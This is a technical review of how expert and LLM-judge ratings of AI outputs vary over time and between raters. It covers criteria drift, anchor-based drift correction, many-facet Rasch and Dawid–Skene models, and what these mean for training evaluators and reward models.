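Lin and colleagues had experts rescore some of their business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25.0% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. The paper doesn't report the number of scores, and the percentages would fit as few as eight. The true share of unchanged scores could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69% if there were eight scores, or from 28% to 48% if there were 80. Scores rose by only about an eighth of a point on average, so the experts as a group hardly changed in severity, but the average could also be this small if two experts had shifted in opposite directions.

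The edited models in that study matched an expert's exact score only 27.9% of the time, but this is less poor than it seems, because experts who rescored the same items matched their own earlier scores only 37.5% of the time. However, no expert changed a score by more than one point, whereas the edited models missed by two points or more in 41.6% of cases. The experts' inconsistency may therefore explain many of the models' one-point errors, but not the larger ones.

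Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) collected far more repeat labels in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*. Ten experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and 15 non-experts (adolescents, parents and teachers) read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, appeared in each dialogue. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. Krippendorff's alpha between a person's first and second sets of labels averaged 0.514 for the experts and 0.394 for the non-experts.

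Alpha between experts was 0.383 in the first round and 0.405 in the second. If we measure disagreement as one minus alpha, experts disagreed with their own earlier labels (0.49) about four-fifths as much as they disagreed with each other (0.61). The comparison is rough because the correction for chance differs between the two cases, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

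*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that people can be inconsistent even about their own preferences. Ten people recruited online chose between two chatbot answers to their own questions, and chose again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 77%. These people were not domain experts, but they know better than anyone else which answer they would like to receive.

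Raters repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%), but the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance. The researchers then tested their reward model only on strong preferences. It was right 72.8% of the time, almost as often as raters repeated their strong preferences.

In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), three disability organisations each appointed a representative, who consulted members and then rated AI-generated images of their community from 1 to 5. One representative rated some of the images again six months later. Quadratic weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most of the ratings that changed moved by one point. This result comes from one person, and the paper doesn't report how many images were rated again.

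Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated items within the same session in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people from a university community, not chosen as experts, used a five-point scale to rate how similar two chatbot responses were. Each saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the responses swapped. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. That is a loose standard, because two different people's ratings were also within one point about 80% of the time.

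The exact repeats are more informative. Raters gave the same score for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24 repeats, the most consistent of the three questions. Yet different raters agreed least on that question, with an alpha of 0.329. Each rater seems to have had a fairly steady idea of what counts as the same meaning, but these ideas differed between raters. This looks like pattern noise, which would remain even if each person rated every pair several times.

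| Source | Raters | Gap | Repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Experts | About 3 months | Not given | 37.5% unchanged, the rest within one point |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | 10 experts | About 3 weeks | 300 | Alpha 0.514 |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | 15 non-experts | About 3 weeks | 450 | Alpha 0.394 |
| *Measuring Preferred Representation* | 1 community representative | 6 months | Not given | Weighted kappa 0.54 |
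| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 non-experts | 3 days | 75 | 68.0% kept the same preference |
| Qiu and colleagues | 8 people not chosen as experts | Same session | 24 per question | 67% to 79% unchanged, the rest within one point |

The tasks and statistics in the table differ too much to show how consistency changes with time. Markiewicz and colleagues cite a study of hate speech labelling in which people agreed with themselves less as time passed. None of the results in the table clearly shows severity drift, in which a rater's scores move mostly in one direction.

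### When grading changes the criteria

An expert's criteria can change within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks of a model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several possible checks for each one, each a short program or instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best matches those grades.

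In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine participants had up to 40 minutes to build checks for a system that picks out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Grading outputs changed the criteria they were using to grade, which the researchers called "criteria drift". Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

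An evaluator trained on all of these grades would receive contradictory targets, because an output with two proper nouns and one ordinary noun would fail early in the session and pass later. Consistent grades can also be misleading. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad. A re-rating study would count those grades as reliable, even though they no longer expressed the participant's opinion.

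Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because new outputs keep raising questions. They point to teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as they discover common errors. Their study was too short to show whether criteria eventually settle, and most participants did only one task.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that people fit their criteria to the particular answers they are shown. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, first from the request alone and then after reading three AI answers to it. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before seeing the answers, but added an average of 4.2 afterwards. Lay people and language models did the same exercise, and all the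 groups tended to add criteria that described features of the answers they had just read.

Some of the new criteria, however, clearly drew on professional knowledge. One dietitian added a ban on recommending the paleo diet after an answer suggested it. In another case, a language model added a requirement to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index. A dietitian who had read the same answers wanted the term left out, so she or he was evidently not just copying what the answers contained.

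Testing both sets of criteria on new outputs from other systems could help distinguish the two explanations. If the revised criteria express a real standard, they should predict an expert's overall verdicts on those outputs better than the original criteria do. If the expert has fitted them to the sample, that advantage should shrink or disappear. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether either set of criteria leads to more reliable scores. They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, then having them review outputs slowly for errors and omissions. Keeping the original list makes later changes visible, so someone can ask why each was made.

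### Does rating make people better raters?

Markiewicz and colleagues argue that annotators learn from the work. In the second round, annotators took 5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6, and felt more competent. The experts also described more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.3 to 3.3 per dialogue, while the non-experts' count hardly changed.

The labels changed systematically between rounds. The total number was almost constant, at 1,821 in the first round and 1,816 in the second, but annotators used "Labeling" 46% more often and "Liking" 25% less often, sometimes replacing "Liking" with "Labeling". They kept only 41% of their original "Liking" labels, compared with 75% for "Door-in-the-face", a more concrete technique. The researchers suggest that people had moved from vague impressions to more specific categories. Experts applied more labels per dialogue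 in the second round and non-experts applied fewer, which roughly cancelled out in the total.

To test whether the later labels were better, the researchers gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and had it label others. Its average overlap with the annotators' majority labels was 0.521 when the examples came from the first round and 0.536 when they came from the second. The later labels had an even smaller advantage when used to fine-tune a smaller model, 0.275 against 0.268.

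These gains are weak evidence of better judgement. After the first round, the researchers held a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. The same annotators then produced the test labels, followed by the second-round labels, so these two sets may match better simply because they share the session's conventions. The annotators' average certainty also rose, from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, but alpha between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that could easily be chance.

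### Comparing systems rated months apart

Drift can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose that experts give an old system an average score of 3.8 in month one, and the same experts give its replacement 3.7 in month four. The new system looks slightly worse. But the experts also scored a set of anchor items in both months, and the average for those identical items fell by 0.3. If the experts became stricter by the same amount for everything, the new system's score on the month-one scale is

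$$\bar X_{\text{new},4}-(\bar A_4-\bar A_1)=3.7-(-0.3)=4.0$$

where $\bar X_{\text{new},4}$ is the new system's average in month four, and $\bar A_1$ and $\bar A_4$ are the anchor averages in months one and four. The new system is now 0.2 points better instead of 0.1 worse.

Without the adjustment, an evaluator trained on both sets of scores would add 0.3 points for whatever distinguishes the old system's writing, just as the difference in severity between Ana and Ben produced a penalty for terse writing.

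The adjustment has an error of its own, because anchor scores also contain occasion noise. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of anchors and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes in their scores. The changes that Lin and colleagues observed have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The table uses that value and, for the moment, treats the two systems' own averages as exact.

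| Anchors | 95% margin for the adjustment | New system's estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.50 | −0.30 to 0.70 |
| 25 | ±0.31 | −0.11 to 0.51 |
| 50 | ±0.22 | −0.02 to 0.42 |
| 100 | ±0.16 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| 400 | ±0.08 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

With ten anchors, the adjustment is too uncertain to show which system is better. Bringing its margin of error below 0.2 takes about 62 anchors. In practice, the systems' averages are uncertain too. With 200 outputs per system and a standard deviation of 1 among their scores, the total margin of error is about ±0.25 even with 100 anchors, so a lead of 0.2 could still be chance.

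Anchors also correct only for changes that affect them in the same way as the new outputs. If experts have begun to dislike long answers, but the anchors are short and the new system is wordy, the anchor scores won't move and the adjustment will miss the change. Anchors should therefore cover a range of styles and include some outputs from the new system's predecessors and competitors. The same people must also rate them on both dates, or a change of staff will look like drift. Statistical models can estimate a separate shift for each rater, but they too need items that were rated on both dates.

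A cleaner solution is to have the experts rate a fresh sample of the old system's outputs in month four, mixed at random with the new system's outputs. The experts then judge both systems by the same standards, including any new criteria. This takes more expert time, but for an important comparison it is probably a better use of that time than a very large set of anchors.

### Keeping targets up to date

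The simplest precaution is to mix earlier items into an expert's normal work without identifying them, since an expert who recognises a repeat may try to reproduce the old answer. For comparisons, the team can also swap the order of the two responses. If the repeats show only occasion noise, the team should average the two ratings rather than discard the older one, because averaging halves the noise variance for that item.

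Every rating should carry a date and the version of the rubric in use. Without them, nobody can tell whether low scores came from a weak system or from experts rating more strictly at the time. Dates also let a developer test an evaluator on only the most recent ratings. An evaluator that does well on last year's ratings and badly on this month's may be reproducing an outdated standard, or it may be struggling with new kinds of output. Anchors help distinguish these explanations because their text stays the same.

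When a criterion changes, the team needs to regrade the older outputs it affects. This can take much less work if experts grade each criterion separately. For example, relaxing a criterion from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, so only the outputs that failed that criterion need regrading. EvalGen collected one overall grade per output, which doesn't show which criterion an output failed. Several of its users asked to grade criteria individually.

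None of these studies compared schedules for retraining an evaluator, but the appropriate response probably depends on the kind of drift. If experts have become uniformly stricter, a developer can subtract a constant from the evaluator's scores or move the pass mark, without retraining. An evaluator that only compares two responses needs no change. Criteria drift requires new ratings and usually retraining. Checking for it makes sense at regular intervals and also whenever the system being evaluated changes substantially, because Shankar and colleagues found that people added criteria when they saw new kinds of output.

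### When to follow the later judgement

A later judgement is easiest to trust when the expert can point to something they missed earlier. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, the community representative lowered some image scores after noticing blindfolds or implausible assistive devices. The paper interprets such changes as learning rather than noise. The examples support this interpretation for those images, since anyone can check whether a picture contains a blindfold, but they don't show that most of the changes were improvements. The paper also acknowledges that the second batch was smaller, which may have given the representative more time for each image.

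An expert who changes a judgement can be right both times. If the recommended dose of a drug changes in March, a doctor can correctly pass an answer in January and fail the same answer in June. The developer should train the evaluator on the June rating and remove or relabel every older target that depends on the old dose.

Other changes deserve more suspicion. The people who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to what the model could do. Experts can also raise their standards because they have seen better systems, so an answer they gave a 4 last year might now get a 3. That does little harm if the evaluator only ranks current systems. But if a 4 means that an answer is safe to send to a patient, its meaning should change only for safety reasons.

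When it is unclear why an expert's score for an item changed, a developer can show other experts the item with both scores and the explanation for each, but without the dates. If they prefer the later score on 40 of 60 such items, the 95% interval for that share is about 54% to 77%, which is reasonable evidence that the later judgements are better by those experts' standards. But if the whole profession's standard has shifted, the other experts will favour the later score because they share the new standard. The developer then has to decide whether the evaluator should follow the profession or keep to the older standard.

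## Statistical models that correct for individual raters

Subtracting the change in anchor scores corrects a single shift between two dates. But each expert on a panel may have a different level of severity, and some may also avoid the ends of the scale. Statistical models can estimate all these habits at once from the ratings. Common choices are the many-facet Rasch model for scores and the Dawid–Skene model for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe".

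### The many-facet Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed his original model for tests. In it, the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. In 1989, John Michael Linacre added further terms, or "facets", including one for the person who marks the work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply this version to ratings of AI outputs:

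$$\log\frac{P_{icrk}}{P_{icr(k-1)}}=\theta_i-\delta_c-\rho_r-\tau_{rk}$$

$P_{icrk}$ is the probability that rater $r$ gives output $i$ a score of $k$ on criterion $c$, so the left side compares two neighbouring scores, such as a 5 and a 4. On the right side, $\theta_i$ is the output's quality, $\delta_c$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and $\rho_r$ is the rater's severity. The threshold at which rater $r$ becomes more likely to give a $k$ than a $k-1$ is $\tau_{rk}$. By convention, each rater's thresholds average zero, so overall severity appears only in $\rho_r$.

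Suppose a rater of average severity is equally likely to give a report a 4 or a 5. For a rater with the same thresholds and a severity one unit higher, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 fall from 0 to −1, so that rater gives the 5 only 27% of the time when choosing between the two. The same severity lowers an excellent report's score less, because almost everyone gives it the top score. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every rating would not account for this difference.

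The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. The table shows how likely each of two equally severe raters is to give each score on a three-point scale to a fairly good output, one unit above the centre.

| Rater's thresholds | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 8% | 35% | 57% |
| −2 and 2 | 4% | 71% | 26% |

The second rater needs much stronger evidence to leave the middle. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore measure overuse of the middle by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, with larger values meaning more overuse. (One sentence in their paper describes raters who avoid the extremes as having closely spaced thresholds, which is the wrong way round.)

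Software fits the model by finding the values for all its terms that make the observed ratings most probable. It estimates that a rater is severe if other people gave the same outputs higher scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* shows that when two test-takers answer the same question, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison between them. In the same way, the model's simple structure lets a rater's severity cancel out when that rater scores two outputs on the same criterion.

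### Why raters must overlap

Suppose Ana scores one set of memos and averages 7, while Ben scores a different set and averages 5. Perhaps Ana is lenient and Ben is harsh, or perhaps Ana's memos were better. The ratings fit both explanations equally well, and collecting more won't help if the two sets remain separate. Unless the team assigned the memos at random, it needs what testing specialists call linkage, which means that Ana and Ben score some of the same memos or that a third rater shares some memos with each of them.

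Estimates of rater severity are less precise when raters share few outputs or are connected only through other raters. If each rating carries random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points and Ana and Ben share 20 memos, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their severity is about ±0.5 points. If they share none, but each shares 20 with Carla, the margin is about ±0.7 because the errors from both comparisons combine. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, but warn that this isn't enough if one group of raters works on outputs that nobody else scores.

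### A changed ranking of summarisation systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on data from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the sample as 639 summaries in one place and 639 articles in another.

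At least two people had scored 371 of the summaries. Quadratic weighted kappa for these ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Many of the scores were 7s, which probably lowered these values. On factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time. The model identified three raters as mostly lenient and three as mostly severe, and one of the severe ones also kept to the middle of the scale.

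T5, a model trained on human-written news summaries, had the highest average score of the AI systems, followed by a similarly trained model and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment for individual raters, two systems trained with human feedback ranked highest, above even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresent the systems because some had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

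This explanation is doubtful because of how OpenAI collected the ratings. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Part of the change in ranking also appeared in a comparison model with no rater terms, which moved the third-placed system up to second. Because so many scores were near 7, a likely reason for the change is the switch to log-odds, which makes a step from 6.8 to 6.9 count for more than a step from 4.0 to 4.1.

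Comparing the systems' adjusted scores is also problematic. If every output were one unit better and every rater one unit harsher, the model would predict exactly the same ratings, so researchers have to choose a zero point, for instance by setting the average severity to zero. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each of the 19 systems and describe no step that aligns the zero points. (They tried a single model with a term for the system, but could not estimate it.) If one system did get harsher raters, its own model could set their average severity to zero, and the adjusted scores would then not correct for the difference.

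Each model also had little data. It estimated up to 90 parameters for the raters, six for each, from about 330 sets of ratings on average. Many summaries had only one rater, so any error in that rater's estimated severity directly affected the summary's adjusted score.

The new ranking may still be right, but no evidence from outside the model supports it, and the paper calls its results a proof of concept. New raters could test the ranking by comparing summaries from T5 and the top human-feedback system side by side and choosing the better one, since a rater's severity does not affect such comparisons.

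### People and LLM judges on one scale

LLM judges differ in severity much more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation.

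On four sets of English essays, the two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range. The averages of 11 LLM judges spanned 15% to 33% of that range. After adjusting for the wider spread expected from eleven judges than from two people, the LLM judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

Sunkavalli corrected each judge by subtracting its average error on a sample of human-scored essays. A sample of 100 essays reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 160, and a sample of ten reduced it to 167. Most of the error remained because the judges and the human markers also rated particular essays differently. On some essay sets, the judges were also harsher on good essays than on weak ones, which can't be fixed by subtracting the same amount from every score.

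The correction mattered most when essays had to reach a pass mark. Judged against the human scores, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. But the correction did not clearly change which judges agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places in that ranking, and all the swaps were small enough to be due to chance.

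*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) placed LLM judges on a scale that human ratings had already set. It used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions about each. The study kept the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed at the values from the human ratings, so any difference between LLMs and people could appear only as a difference in severity or scale use. All nine LLMs were more inclined than the median person to give a comment a higher hatefulness rating.

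However, one number per judge did not describe the difference well. The LLMs were especially ready to apply the general label "hate speech", but tended to be reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for genocide. Some also became more reluctant overall when the questions came in reverse order.

Sachdeva and Boudol found problems with scale use too. Thresholds should rise from one answer to the next, so that "strongly agree" takes more than "agree". In a model fitted to the LLMs' ratings alone, the thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, so some middle answers were not the most likely choice for any comment. Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was still 0.758, which shows that judges can agree well on a scale whose steps don't work as intended. The collection's creators had earlier found the same fault in people's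 ratings on the genocide question and reduced it to two answers.

Results on the SummEval benchmark illustrate the risk of fitting one model to different groups of raters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to 17 LLM judges and another to SummEval's three experts and five crowdworkers together. For the seven largest judges, the correlation between the two models' quality estimates was 0.41. When the researchers left out the crowdworkers, it rose to 0.69. The crowdworkers' scores were almost unrelated to the experts', as Narayanan found, and a model with one quality term per summary can only combine both groups' scores into a single estimate.

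Cong and colleagues also compared the residuals, the differences between ratings that quality, severity, criteria and thresholds did not explain. Across summaries, the size of the experts' residuals was almost uncorrelated with the size of the LLM judges' residuals (0.09). Correcting an LLM judge's severity would therefore not make it uncertain about the same summaries as the experts.

### How much a severity correction can gain

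How much a correction can help depends on how much of the variation in ratings comes from rater severity. The table uses published variance estimates for three panels to show what would happen if a correction removed severity completely.

| Panel | Variance from severity | Reliability of one rating | After a perfect correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, HealthBench | 2% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Reviewers, NeurIPS 2014 | 9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
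| LLM judges, Brazilian essays | 17% | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The reviewers' figures are probably too high because they had discussed the papers. For the LLM judges, reliability means consistency with other LLM judges. Even so, the physicians would gain almost nothing. A more detailed model could add a term for each combination of rater and criterion, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for their ten questions. This could correct for a psychiatrist who is harsh only about disclaimers, but it needs many more shared ratings. It also treats the harshness as an error, when it may be that psychiatrist's considered view of good care.

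### The Dawid–Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 model for labels assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has their own error rates. The model records these rates in a confusion matrix. The matrix below is an invented example for a doctor who checks chatbot replies.

| True label | Doctor says "harmful" | Doctor says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70% | 30% |
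| Safe | 5% | 95% |

This doctor is 14 times as likely to rate a reply "harmful" when it is harmful as when it is safe, so a "harmful" verdict is strong evidence. The doctor is only about three times as likely to rate a reply "safe" when it is safe as when it is harmful, so a "safe" verdict is weaker evidence. A majority vote would give both verdicts equal weight.

To combine several raters, the model multiplies the evidence from each:

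$$P(c\mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_R)\;\propto\;\pi_c\prod_{r=1}^{R}C_r(c,\ell_r)$$

Here $c$ is a possible true label, $\pi_c$ is how common it is, $\ell_r$ is the label that rater $r$ gave, and $C_r(c,\ell_r)$ is the entry in that rater's confusion matrix. The symbol $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, whichever label is true. They vote yes, no and no, and both labels are equally common. The likelihood of these votes is $0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.144$ if the true label is "yes" and $0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.036$ if it is "no". The probability of "yes" is $0.144/0.180=0.8$, even though most of the raters voted "no". It would take six of the weaker raters to outvote the strong one. If the true label were "yes" for only one item in ten, the probability would drop to 0.31.

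In practice nobody knows the raters' accuracies, so the model must estimate them along with the labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the two alternating steps. The first step uses the current confusion matrices to calculate the probability of each label for every item, as above. The second step treats those probabilities as the truth and recalculates the matrices and the label frequencies. If a rater said "yes" to 45 of 50 items that are almost certainly "yes", the new estimate for that entry is about 0.9. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The initial probabilities for an item are often each label's share of the votes.

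The ratings alone can't show whether most raters are usually right or usually wrong, because swapping all the labels gives an equally good fit. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) therefore requires every rater to do better than guessing. Another option is to start from some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items to set the starting values for two LLM classifiers.

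The basic model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. Han and colleagues tested this assumption on about 4,000 dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early decay. The model did not reproduce how the dentists' votes were distributed across the X-rays. Versions with a difficulty term for each X-ray did better, presumably because several dentists tend to miss the same faint lesion. But a good fit doesn't prove that the inferred diagnoses are right.

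Dawid–Skene is also poorly suited to fine rating scales. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the model needs $K(K-1)$ parameters per rater for $K$ categories, which is 20 for a five-point scale, and that its assumption of separate classes is wrong if quality varies continuously.

### Schools of thought and shared mistakes

Dawid–Skene estimates a rater's accuracy from agreement with other raters, so it can rate a competent expert as inaccurate for holding a minority view. Suppose seven experts follow one school of thought and three follow another, and the schools give different labels to 40% of the outputs. The model will treat the larger school's labels as correct and estimate that the other three experts are right only 60% of the time, like the weak raters in the example above.

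A developer can check for this by measuring how often the low-scoring raters agree with one another. Two careless raters who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 52% of yes/no items, while two raters who faithfully follow the same school of thought agree on nearly all of them.

Shared mistakes can distort the model's estimates in the same way. Suppose that the two weaker raters in the example always make the same errors, perhaps because they trained together. They then agree on every item, so the model estimates that both are perfectly accurate. The strong rater agrees with them on $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=58\%$ of items, so the model estimates that rater's accuracy at 58%. When the strong rater votes "yes" and the other two vote "no", the model now gives "no" with near certainty, although "yes" is still the better answer.

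Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows how serious correlated errors can be for LLM judges. Nine judges from seven model families labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and the majority label of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Nine votes with that correlation are equivalent to only $9/(1+8\times0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent votes.

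On this dataset, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time and a simple majority vote 72.0%. On three others, the methods differed by less than one percentage point. All nine judges were wrong on 5% of the items in the first dataset, and no weighting of the votes can recover the right answer when every judge chose the same wrong one. Human experts may share fewer mistakes, but their common training makes some overlap likely.

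The Rasch model does not correct mistakes that raters share either, because it measures each rater's severity relative to the others. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) used a related model that separates a rater's bias from that rater's inconsistency. The 63 raters were certified experts who scored mathematics lessons and met every two weeks to align their standards. A developer could use such estimates to correct biased raters' scores and give less weight to inconsistent raters. But Hardy warns that an evaluator would still learn any bias that the raters share.

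### Do corrected targets train better evaluators?

Direct evidence is thin, and the clearest test comes from a study of speech quality, *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (Akrami and Gamper, 2022). Crowdworkers had rated recordings from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated how far each person's ratings were, on average, above or below other people's ratings of the same recordings, and subtracted that difference. For most raters, this brought their ratings closer to those of people left out of the calculation, which suggests that the correction captured real and fairly stable habits.

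Correcting the training ratings for individual raters had a tiny effect on a trained evaluator. The evaluator's correlation with the test ratings rose from 0.756 to 0.759, and its typical error fell from 0.611 to 0.608. But the researchers knew who had rated only 8,190 of about 144,000 training recordings, so about 94% of the training data stayed uncorrected. They call the results preliminary.

Akrami and Gamper also corrected the test ratings for another of their models, and its correlation rose from 0.770 to 0.800. The model had not changed, so this shows only that it matched the corrected ratings better. A second type of correction, which also rescaled each rater's scores, cut the typical error from 0.586 to 0.392, while the correlation stayed almost the same. Much of that drop probably came from moving the test scores closer together, which makes errors smaller.

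Research on automated essay marking supports the same conclusion. The project report *Robust automated essay scoring method integrating deep neural networks* describes how scoring models perform worse when their training grades contain rater effects, and proposes training on grades from a Rasch-type model instead. This is most likely to help when each essay has only a few markers from a larger pool, because differences in their severity then don't average out.

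Han and colleagues found in a simulation that a classifier learned better from label probabilities, such as the 0.8 in the example, than from the most likely label. But they gave the classifier the true probabilities, so the simulation doesn't test whether Dawid–Skene estimates them well.

None of these studies trained a reward model on experts' ratings with and without a correction. A developer could test the effect by training two copies of an evaluator, one on raw ratings and one on corrected ratings, and comparing both with the average ratings of a new panel in which every expert scores every item. Applying the same correction to the panel's ratings would favour the copy trained on corrected ratings. The experiment requires a record of who gave each rating, which takes almost no effort to keep but is missing from many datasets.

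## Rater training, discussion and the choice of what to rate

Statistical corrections start from finished ratings, which don't show whether an expert misread a paragraph or gave a considered opinion. The people who collect the ratings can find out by asking the expert. They also decide what kind of answer experts may give, how many experts see each item, and which items stay in the dataset.

### Calibration before rating

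In a calibration session, experts score the same practice items separately and then compare results. Where their scores differ, they explain their reasons, and the team clarifies the instructions or adds an example. The experts then rate the real items alone. An expert who learns that colleagues give a 4 where she gives a 3 can adjust how strictly she scores, and experts who interpret a criterion differently can agree on one interpretation.

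It is hard to say how much these sessions help. The psychiatrists' reliability was poor after a 90-minute session, but there was no uncalibrated panel for comparison, so the session's effect is unknown. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.70 in a first round of rating to 0.86 in a second. It attributes the improvement on one criterion, relevance, to fuller guidelines, but anything else that changed between the rounds could also have contributed.

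A team could test whether calibration helps by calibrating a random half of its experts and comparing the two halves. The calibrated experts should agree with each other more and also predict the ratings of outside experts better than the uncalibrated ones do. The second check is needed because a session in which everyone adopts the most senior person's taste also raises agreement.

### Scores, comparisons and reasons

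When one expert compares two responses, the expert's severity cancels out, but the rater-by-item and occasion effects remain. The noise in the comparison has variance $2(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2)$, where $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of those two effects. If a different expert scored each response, the noise variance would be $2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2)$, where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of severity. With the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS reviewers, using one expert for both responses would remove about 16% of the noise variance. For the HealthBench physicians, who differed little in overall severity, it would remove about 3%. An expert who scores both responses separately gives the same benefit if the developer uses only the gap between the two scores.

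HelpSteer2-Preference found that the best model trained on comparisons did about as well as the best model trained on scores, but only when training used the strength of each preference. A model trained on comparisons scored 91.5% on RewardBench when the loss recorded only which response won, and 92.7% when "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". A model trained first on scores and then on comparisons reached 93.7%, or 94.1% after a further adjustment to its parameters. These gains are small, but an expert who has read both responses can provide both scores and a comparison with little extra work.

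The order of the responses may also affect ratings. The raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Assigning the order at random would have distinguished between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues did not let raters mark a tie, because they wanted them to look harder for small differences. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied what ties contribute to training. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained two smaller reward models on its labels. They varied the share of ties but kept the number of training pairs the same. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

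| Share of ties | 1-billion-parameter model | 2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed until every pair was a tie. At that point the models learned nothing useful, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly. Liu and colleagues conclude that some ties help, but most of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. They also never trained on the decided pairs alone, so when 75% of the pairs were ties, the other 25% might have done just as well without them.

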